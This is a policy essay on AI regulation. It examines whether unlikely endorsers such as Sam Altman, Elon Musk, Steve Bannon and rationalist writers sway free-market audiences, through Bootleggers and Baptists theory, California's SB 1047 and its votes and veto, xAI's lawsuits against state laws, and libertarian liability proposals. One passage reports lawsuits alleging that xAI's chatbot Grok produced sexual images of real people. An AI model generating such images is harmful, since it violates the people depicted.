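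Two years later Altman took nearly the opposite position. He told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* noted that a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation in 2023. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023 and had also supported an agency, called the change an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025). The heads of AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft also urged a hands-off approach at the 2025 hearing, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*.

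The audience had also changed. In 2023 the senators mainly wanted to know how to restrain AI. The 2025 hearing was about beating China, and Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. If so, sceptics had the same reason to discount him as the listeners in the 1978 pollution experiment. A sceptic can learn very little about whether licences are needed from a witness who supports or opposes them depending on what senators want.

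### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen already had a theory to explain executives like Altman, which the economist Bruce Yandle had published in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s. He expected companies to oppose the expensive ones and was surprised that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

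His explanation draws on laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Both groups gained, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

Yandle argued in a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, that social regulation lasts only when both groups want it. Baptists make the moral case in public, while the much less visible bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. The bootleggers also care about the details of the regulation, because a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays helps them but a ban on drinking it would not.

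One of his examples is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s, which closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Timber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. Environmentalists celebrated too, because the owls' habitat was protected.

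In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied the Baptists and Bootleggers theory to AI three weeks after Altman's first testimony. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen did not name Altman, but the resemblance was obvious. He later said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

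Andreessen also changed the story's ending, writing, "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win." After the 2008 financial crisis, he argues, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and the same banks grew much larger. In Yandle's version, the Baptists get a ban on Sunday alcohol sales and the environmentalists get protection for owls, whereas Andreessen's reformers get nothing and serve as cover for the profiteers, even when they are right about the danger.

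This weakens the hope that an unlikely messenger will persuade free-market listeners. A listener who accepts Andreessen's argument can believe that the speaker is honest, and even that the danger is real, and still oppose a licensing law because they expect large companies to take it over.

Andreessen also argued that AI is mathematics and code, with no goals of its own, and that believers in extinction risk cannot say what would prove them wrong. He accepted that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but he thought existing laws covered those harms, and he wanted governments and companies to use AI for defence.

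Free-market readers needed little persuading about the theory. Yandle's articles appeared in *Regulation*, a magazine that the libertarian Cato Institute now publishes, and the libertarian magazine Reason recorded an interview with him called *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Broughel, whose paper criticising the pause letter came a few months after Andreessen's essay, had the same worry about licences.

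### Whom the theory fits

Altman fits the bootlegger role best. He asked for licences above a capability threshold, and Yandle expects bootleggers to care about that kind of detail. The threshold would spare small companies at first, but it would catch any rival that grew strong enough to compete with OpenAI. Still, a bootlegger should keep supporting a law that benefits him, and Altman dropped his proposal while OpenAI was still one of the leaders. Perhaps licences had become less useful to him, because by 2025 more rivals could train comparable models and an American licence would not stop the Chinese ones. He may also have meant what he said in 2023 and later found it inconvenient.

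Other large companies wanted different things. Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at the 2023 hearing, resisted a new agency under hard questioning from Graham and would accept licences only for some tools. Senior executives from Google and Microsoft signed the extinction statement, but none from Meta, which published its models for others to use, did. Meta's absence fits Andreessen's account, since licences threatened open models most. Mostaque is a counterexample, because his company, Stability AI, also gave away its best-known model, yet he signed both 2023 texts.

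The pause letter proposed a six-month halt on models above the level of GPT-4. This would have left GPT-4 on sale and kept better models off the market, much as the owl restrictions kept other people's timber off it. OpenAI was therefore the most obvious bootlegger, but Altman did not sign. Mostaque, Leahy and Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year, did sign, and they could have used the six months to catch up. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it is different from established companies keeping out newcomers.

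The theory fits most of the other signers badly. Hinton had recently left Google, Bengio and Russell were professors, and Wozniak had no AI company to protect in 2023 or 2025. If the theory applies to them at all, they are Baptists. Andreessen partly anticipated this objection by counting anyone who receives a salary or grants for spreading alarm about AI as probably a Bootlegger too, including professional AI safety researchers. Under that definition, almost no one who studies the risk for a living can count as sincere.

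Andreessen would also fail the same test. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. The critic Alan Jacobs, in a set of marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, complained that Andreessen condemned other people's financial interests without ever examining his own. That interest doesn't make Andreessen's argument wrong, but free-market audiences seem to have been more willing to ask about money when the speaker wanted rules. Andreessen was saying what they expected of him. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto he published in October 2023 as a defence of "libertarian capitalism".

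A list of signatures may be the wrong place to look for bootleggers, because the bootleggers in Yandle's theory usually stay out of sight, though he thought some companies posed as Baptists during the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty. The claim that bootleggers always win fits this case poorly, because two years after Altman asked for a licensing agency, Congress had not created one and he no longer wanted it.

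### Bannon, Beck and the populist right

For the 2025 statement, the institute recruited well beyond the technology industry. It named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck in the first lines of its announcement. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and pointed out that they came from both left and right. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported on the statement.

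Right-wing populists differ from libertarians in that they distrust the technology companies and their owners, and many of them are happy to use the state against both. Bannon wanted the government to regulate the largest internet companies like utilities years before he signed the 2025 letter on superintelligence, so supporting a ban on it did not conflict with his principles. People who favor free markets should therefore treat his signature much like one from a habitual supporter of regulation, as weak evidence that the ban is needed. Beck is harder to classify, because he has at times called himself a libertarian and built his audience among people who wanted smaller government.

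Both men could still influence Republican voters, since people often listen to their own side. But Republicans who dislike Silicon Valley and Republicans who dislike regulators are different audiences, and the statement gave the second group little reason to change their views.

Ball, who belongs to that second group, called the statement counterproductive and silly, according to thezvi. He argued that any real version of the policy would need a global body with enormous power, and that few signers would enjoy endorsing one. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared goal first and work out the plan later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made a similar point by citing child labour, which campaigners opposed before anyone had defined "child"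 or "labour".

Ball objected mainly to the condition that developers must first show superintelligence to be safe, because he could not see how research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed that the organisers included the condition to win over people like Ball.

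## Elon Musk and California's SB 1047

Elon Musk endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 26 August 2024, and the State Assembly voted on it two days later. Hardly any of the legislators who usually oppose regulation voted for it.

### Musk's warnings from 2014 to 2023

Musk had been warning about AI for about ten years. In October 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon" and suggested that governments might need to oversee it. He made this case directly to politicians on 15 July 2017, when Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, interviewed him at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island. Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* that Musk called for swift government intervention. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk complained that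 people would not know how to react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people". He wanted a new agency to study the technology before writing rules.

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was not persuaded. He told Musk that he had spent much of his time in office trying to get rid of regulations and was surprised to hear someone propose them "before we know exactly what we're dealing with" (KPBS, 2017). Broughel made the same objection to the pause letter six years later. Ducey also doubted that policymakers could do much beyond pushing for a slowdown, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. Musk replied that most companies working on AI would "squawk" about regulation, but not his.

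John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was much more receptive, and said he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. He had less reason to resist it, though two governors are too small a sample to show that this explains the difference.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, was no friendlier to Musk than Ducey was. Within a week he published *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* (Hagemann, 2017), objecting that Musk wanted strict rules in advance because of hypothetical disasters. Musk did not win over the Center even though it was unusually open-minded for a free-market audience. Its president, Jerry Taylor, had changed his own mind about climate change and later spoke in the climate videos that Goldberg and colleagues tested.

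At the conference, Musk also met privately with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that their offices confirmed they had discussed letting carmakers sell directly to customers. Many states require sales through dealerships, which is a nuisance for Tesla. A cynic would notice that Musk opposed rules that cost him money and asked for rules that would mostly burden other people, but a libertarian might well agree with him about dealerships, since laws that protect car dealers from competition are a standard example of regulatory capture.

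By 2023 Musk's interests had changed, because he was starting his own AI company. He registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the pause letter appeared in March, signed the letter, and announced the company to the public in July. The registration date weakens the defence that he joined the AI race only after failing to stop it, although registering a company commits its owner to very little. In September, as the owner of an AI company, he called for a federal "referee" for AI after a private meeting of technology executives and senators.

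### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final version covered developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million modifying one. It also set a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest models so far had probably used about a tenth of that, according to a Senate committee analysis from that spring in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, so the bill targeted the next generation of models.

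Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a detailed safety protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down promptly. After training, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

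Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued companies that broke the rules. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection against retaliation. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the definition of a covered model. The bill also called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

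The fines were moderate by industry standards. The version of the bill that Assembly committees studied in early summer capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. A company that had spent $100 million on computing would have risked $10 million the first time and $30 million after that, plus any damages.

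Unlike the licences Altman requested in 2023, SB 1047 did not require an official to approve a model before its release, which made it easier in that respect for a libertarian to accept. But its duties applied before anyone had suffered harm, and a regulator could change who they covered, so it failed the tests that Broughel and similar critics apply.

### Who supported and opposed it

The campaign groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. After Wiener accepted several of its suggestions, Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, saying that its "benefits likely outweigh the costs" (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*).

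OpenAI came out against the bill the week before Musk's post and wanted Congress to act instead. Other opponents included Marc Andreessen, Dean Ball, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the US Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations. Democrats also spoke against the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and San Francisco mayor London Breed.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by treating new models less favourably than versions of existing ones. Wiener replied that his thresholds would exempt almost every start-up. The theory of bootleggers and Baptists does not explain these positions well, because OpenAI, the obvious candidate for bootlegger, was lobbying against the bill. Perhaps the bill did not suit a bootlegger, because it imposed duties on the leading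 companies without limiting who could compete with them.

A Senate committee analysis also used the industry's own statements against it, quoting Altman's testimony to Congress that safety tests were vital and noting that seven companies, including OpenAI, had promised the White House in 2023 to take similar precautions voluntarily. It quoted the pause letter at length and named Musk among its signers, so legislators had a record of his opinion of the danger months before he endorsed the bill. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opened instead with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies.

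### The "tough call"

Musk endorsed the bill on X, which he owns, on 26 August. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote, but he concluded that California "should probably pass" it. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* printed the whole post.

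The last part of the post was a poor way to persuade free-market readers. Musk said he had wanted regulation all along, so readers who believed him had no reason to give his endorsement more weight than that of any habitual supporter of regulation. He might have done better to stress how often he complains about regulators.

Yet Ghaffary called the endorsement unexpected, and its timing does look odd. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July. Three days later he announced that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters from California to Texas in protest at a new state law on schools and gender identity. Few people would have predicted that he would then support a regulatory bill by a San Francisco Democrat, especially one by Wiener, a prominent defender of laws like the one Musk was protesting.

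Right-leaning news outlets reported the endorsement with little enthusiasm or hostility. The Washington Times (2024) recalled that Musk had signed the pause letter and put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 20%, and noted that he had started an AI company anyway. Readers could take that as a sign that he was worried enough to accept rules for his own business, or as a reason not to take his worries seriously.

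### What Musk stood to gain and lose

The best argument that Musk's support was sincere is that the bill would have applied to him. xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, thought the legislation would probably affect him personally. xAI planned to train some of the largest models in the world, which would soon have put it over the bill's $100 million threshold.

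xAI might even have had more to do than its rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023 and had begun to build testing programmes. xAI was not among the seven companies that did so. If the bill turned those promises into law, the older companies would have had a head start on compliance, and xAI would have had to spend proportionally more to catch up.

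The endorsement also put Musk at odds with his own investors. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, had invested in xAI that spring and had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. Some of the people Musk expected to upset were presumably friends and business partners, which makes his support more credible.

The main evidence for a competitive motive is Musk's history with OpenAI. He co-founded it in 2015, fell out with Altman, and had sued the company twice by August 2024. OpenAI had just opposed the bill, so by supporting it Musk could present himself as responsible and Altman as having changed his mind about regulation. The whistleblower rules might also have helped Musk by making it easier for unhappy OpenAI employees to take their concerns to the state. Hetzner reported that, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, nearly half of OpenAI's AI governance staff had left.

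But SB 1047 seems unlikely to have won xAI any business. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the bill would have let OpenAI keep training, with extra paperwork that xAI would also have needed. It seems the bill would have hurt xAI more than its rivals. A wish to embarrass Altman is a more plausible selfish motive than profit.

Musk's ties to the bill's supporters are another reason for caution about his sincerity. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund sponsored the bill, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had advised xAI on safety since its launch. Musk therefore had a safety adviser close to the campaign and was not an outsider who reluctantly came round to the bill. This makes his support less independent, though probably better informed.

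The endorsement also required fairly little of Musk. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, a veto was still possible, and Musk had said only that California should "probably" pass the bill. He does not appear to have spent heavily on the campaign for it, though he spent more than $250 million that year to help elect Trump and other Republicans.

### How legislators voted

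The table gives the vote totals from LegiScan's *Votes* and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It includes the party split where the list of names or the size of each party is enough to work it out.

| Floor vote in 2024 | For | Against | Not voting | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 | Probably 32 of 32 | Probably 0 of 8 |
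| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 15 | 46 of 62 | 2 of 17 |
| Senate, final vote, 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 | Probably 30 of 31 | Probably 0 of 9 |

The Senate figures by party are inferred from the vote totals. In May, the Senate had 32 Democrats and the bill received 32 votes in favour. By the end of August, one senator had switched parties, leaving 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, and the vote was 30 to 9. Other combinations could produce the same totals, but votes along party lines are the simplest explanation.

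The Assembly figures come from the names of the 48 members who voted yes. Other published totals range from 41–9 in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) to 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The totals probably differ because members can add or change their votes after the roll call.

Wiener's office called the Assembly vote bipartisan, but only two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill. Both were in their last months in the Assembly, so neither had to worry about a Republican primary like the one Bob Inglis lost. Musk may have influenced one or both of them, but the bill would have passed without their votes because it needed 41 and had 46 from Democrats.

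The other 15 Republicans in the Assembly voted no or did not vote. Late August 2024 was close to the best opportunity Musk could have had to win Republican legislators over on AI, since he had become one of the most important supporters of their party's presidential candidate six weeks earlier.

Opposition increased in the Senate. If the party-line reading is right, only one Republican voted against the bill in May and the other seven did not vote, but three days after Musk's post all nine voted no. Committee votes show that opposition had been growing since the early summer, so there is little reason to conclude that Musk turned them against the bill. In June the Assembly's privacy committee passed it with eight Democrats in favour and its three Republicans absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. The judiciary committee passed it in July by 9 votes to 1, and the appropriations committee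 on 15 August by 11 to 3. Musk's endorsement did not visibly reverse the trend.

Legislators had only two days to reconsider after Musk's endorsement, and some may have already promised their votes. A comparison with a similar bill that Musk did not endorse would be better evidence than these vote totals. The roll calls can rule out a large effect, since Musk did not win over a group of free-market legislators and the bill would have reached the governor without his help.

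### What else changed that August

Even if more Republicans had voted yes, Musk could not have claimed all the credit, because Wiener had just made the bill much milder. Wiener announced the main amendments on 15 August, and the Assembly amended the text on 19 and 22 August.

The first draft of the bill required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Industry groups complained that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. By late August, developers only had to take "reasonable care" to avoid severe harm. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, explained that the amendments also abolished a planned Frontier Model Division and its power to charge fees. They removed the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to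 regulate large AI models* reported that the new version also limited the attorney general's power to sue. The one notable change that made the bill stricter moved the first annual audits from 2028 to 2026.

These concessions addressed some of the usual free-market complaints about new agencies and legal threats. They satisfied Anthropic but did not win over the Republicans or OpenAI. This suggests that most opponents objected less to the bill's details than to a state regulating frontier AI at all, a view that any endorser would find hard to change.

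The public supported the bill far more than Republicans in the Legislature did. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that nearly 80% of American voters supported it in a September YouGov poll. The poll came too late to show what people thought before Musk's post, and a national figure is a poor guide to the views of free-market voters. Most voters had probably never read the bill, so their support may reflect little more than a liking for the word "safety".

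### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He thought it too broad, because it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He would have preferred a law about AI that is used in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He also said that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California and that he had signed 17 other AI bills in recent weeks.

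Newsom's first argument resembles one that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made in the spring, that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He chose Fei-Fei Li, a well-known computer scientist, to lead a group of researchers in proposing better rules. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and her own AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

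Musk was poorly placed to persuade Newsom. The two had quarrelled publicly in July over a doctored video of Kamala Harris that Musk shared, and in September Newsom signed bills intended partly to restrict such videos before elections. A conservative celebrity's support may appeal to Republicans but annoy the Democrats whose votes a bill needs, just as Trump's endorsement in October 2020 made Democrats less willing to take a Covid vaccine. There is no sign that this happened in the Assembly, where three-quarters of the Democrats voted for the bill, and many people were urging Newsom to veto it.

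### xAI takes the states to court

In 2017, Musk assured Ducey that his companies would not complain about AI regulation. Since December 2025, xAI has gone to court against AI laws in three states.

The first was another California law, AB 2013, from the same legislative session as SB 1047. It requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it violated constitutional protections of property and free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

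xAI appealed. By July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a ruling later in the year, and listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies already working to comply. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, took the state's side in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), because it thinks the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

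On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. It argued that the law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). It also claimed that the law was too vague and that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Both sides then asked the court to pause enforcement, and it agreed, HR Dive reported.

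The third law, in Minnesota, restricts the use of AI to make nude images of people without their consent. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that a court rejected xAI's first request to block the law and that the company tried again in September. This is the least flattering of the three cases for Musk, since xAI was also facing lawsuits from people who said its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of them.

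None of these laws is about catastrophic risk. Someone could consistently want strict rules against AI that helps build biological weapons but no rules on hiring software or training data, and Ball holds roughly that view. SB 1047 would also have protected trade secrets more than AB 2013 does, since it would have given the attorney general the full safety protocol but exempted the protocol from the state's public records law.

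Musk's reasoning in 2024 was broader, however. He wanted AI regulated like any product that is a potential risk to the public, and fake nude images are plainly a risk to the people in them. The lawsuits could also weaken rules meant to prevent catastrophe. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that the California case matters beyond one modest law because of the constitutional arguments it previews. If forcing a company to describe its training data violates free speech, a company could make the same argument against having to publish a safety plan.

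California now has a law of that kind, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Musk does not seem to have backed it publicly the way he backed SB 1047, although it was milder and gave him less reason to hesitate. But none of xAI's three lawsuits challenges it.

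The best evidence that Musk's company xAI accepts some rules against catastrophe is that in July 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while attacking other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. The code is voluntary, but signing gave regulators a standard to hold xAI to, and Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI's choice fits the view that Musk distinguishes between catastrophic risk and other reasons for regulation. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because signing also makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with European law.

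Free-market audiences may well think better of Musk for the lawsuits, because they like to see a company fight state mandates in the name of free speech. The suits give him stronger libertarian credentials than he had in 2024. Sceptics can also use them to make a simple version of the self-interest objection, that Musk supported a law that never took effect but sued over laws that did.

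## Libertarians in the rationalist community who ask for AI limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander have asked for limits on AI for years. None of them owns an AI company, so free-market readers can't dismiss them as easily as they can Musk, who owns one. All three distrust regulators on many other subjects, although "libertarian" describes some of them better than others.

### What the three writers believe

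Yudkowsky has called himself a "small-l libertarian", meaning he shares the outlook but has no tie to the Libertarian Party. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) partly reflects that outlook. One of its main examples is intravenous food for babies whose intestines do not work. American hospitals used a soybean formula that could damage the babies' livers, because the Food and Drug Administration had not approved a fish-oil formula available in Europe. But Yudkowsky also blames the incentives of doctors and researchers, so his complaint is not purely libertarian.

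Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to restrict AI far more than SB 1047 would have. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he said he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and he thought countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. A libertarian can accept state force against someone who is about to kill people much more easily than a permanent international body with power over every large computing cluster.

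Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, founded Balsa Research, which campaigns against the Jones Act. That 1920 law reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships with mostly American crews. In *AI #132 Part 2* he reviewed an article against AI rules by Peter Goettler, the head of the Cato Institute. Mowshowitz dismissed it as mostly a "cut-and-paste job" of Cato's standard arguments, but conceded that those arguments have force in most contexts. He supported SB 1047, and he wants the government to know what the leading labs are training and to be able to stop them.

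Alexander, a psychiatrist, is the least libertarian of the three. He once wrote a *Non-Libertarian FAQ* attacking the philosophy, but warned when he reposted it in 2017 that it no longer completely reflected his views. By then he had outlined a politics of lightly regulated markets and a guaranteed income, close to the "liberal-tarian" mixture that Broockman and colleagues found among technology founders. He can be scathing about bureaucracy, and has described giving up a small questionnaire study because his hospital's ethics board made it too burdensome. He also supported SB 1047.

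### Why a libertarian might want slower progress

The LessWrong post *Why libertarians are advocating for regulation on AI* gives an explanation for this apparent inconsistency. The usual objection to regulation is that it slows progress, but someone who expects a technology to kill everyone wants it slowed. A libertarian can think the Food and Drug Administration delays good medicines by years and still hope that a regulator will delay superintelligence.

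This works only if the rules slow the dangerous research and not something else. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by another member of the community, consists of four short stories in which the rules fail to do that. In the first, an engineer worries about what a new model can do, but her manager threatens to fire her unless she works on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator checks for that. In the second, officials grant computing power to defence contractors and refuse it to a harmless safety experiment.

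In the third story, the United States closes its AI laboratories. Researchers move abroad, and within four years the world is back where it started, except that the leading work now takes place in countries that care less about safety. In the last story, a licensing law eliminates open-source AI and doubles the profits of the largest companies.

The writer does not expect all of this to happen, and some of the stories contradict each other. Still, they challenge a worried libertarian better than Broughel's paper does, because the writer accepts that AI might kill everyone. A worldwide ceiling on computing power, like the one Yudkowsky wants, would avoid the problem in the first story because it leaves officials little to judge. It would not help with the third unless nearly every country joined.

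### A skewed sample

Commenters on the LessWrong post inferred from its argument that libertarians who ask for rules must be unusually pessimistic about AI, since libertarians need a very strong reason to do so. By this reasoning, they may be a skewed sample, and their support for rules may not show that libertarians in general are worried.

The estimates these people have published fit this. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 33%, and placed Yudkowsky above 90%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, put it at about 5% over the next 20 years, and he asked for much less. He wanted a huge private research effort on controlling AI, and laboratories that voluntarily let independent auditors test their models. He was wary of government regulation, because "Lina Khan-types" would be writing it. (Khan, who was then chair of the Federal Trade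 Commission, was unpopular with many technology investors.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 people in technology lean libertarian. If AI doesn't need rules, 2% of them mistakenly decide that it does, which produces 100 endorsers. If it does need rules, 10% decide so, which produces 500. Campaigners can find plenty of endorsers to quote in either case, so a listener who hears from three of them learns almost nothing about whether AI needs rules. Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers works when the listener picks an opponent of regulation and asks for his opinion, but it mostly fails when the listener hears from that opponent only because he endorsed the rule.

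The three writers' views are not independent, because Alexander and Mowshowitz both spent years in a community that Yudkowsky built and learned much of the argument from him. It would be more informative to know what share of all libertarians in technology want rules, and how that share has changed as AI models have improved.

### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, has tried to address libertarians in their own terms. He argues that people should pay for the harm they do to others. In his view, someone who takes a large risk with other people's property and could not pay for the damage is in effect stealing from them. Liability insurance is the normal remedy, but nobody could collect after human extinction. Soares instead proposes "apocalypse insurance", in which AI companies would pay everyone in advance for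 the risk they impose, and stop if they could not afford it. He doesn't think existing institutions could run such a scheme. In practice he wants governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown, which he describes as a last resort after his own technical research failed to solve the problem.

One reader calculated the premium from expert forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100. Assuming that the world is worth 20 years of its economic output and that the companies pay in 77 equal instalments, the reader arrived at about $100 billion a year, and worried that this charge could prevent a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. Another reader objected by quoting the libertarian theorist Murray Rothbard, who thought a threat justified force only if it was "palpable, immediate, and direct", because vague future threats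 could excuse any tyranny.

Rothbard's rule gives a strict libertarian a principled reason to reject the scheme. For everyone else, the problem is agreeing on a price, because a company that puts the risk at one in a million will offer almost nothing and Yudkowsky would not accept any sum.

### Hanson and Caplan

Robin Hanson, Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen, free-market economists at George Mason University in Virginia, are probably the best test of whether these writers can persuade libertarians, because they have known the rationalists for years and have read their arguments.

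Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog before LessWrong existed, and in 2008 they argued there at length. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve its own design so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress usually consists of many small innovations, which spread between competing firms, so no single project is likely to get that far ahead. He has since argued that much of the fear of AI is a fear that our descendants will have different values, and that this would happen without AI too.

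Without changing his mind about the danger, Hanson has offered a free-market remedy to those who worry about it. Under his proposal of "foom liability" ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway improvement), AI developers would owe extra damages for accidents that resembled the early stages of a takeover. The proposal closely resembles Soares's insurance, but it charges companies only after a smaller accident has happened, so nobody has to agree on the probability of extinction first.

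Caplan, who is known for betting on his opinions, made a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. He paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after an apocalypse. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129, so the bet is good for him if he thinks the world has at least a 65% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky's side of the bet would be a bad one for somebody who puts the chance of doom at only 10% or even 30%.

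Caplan regards his long record of winning bets as evidence of good judgement. That record is less useful here because most of his bets are not about rare disasters. A reader who had worked at a hedge fund, commenting on Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, warned that a single loss can wipe out a run of small wins.

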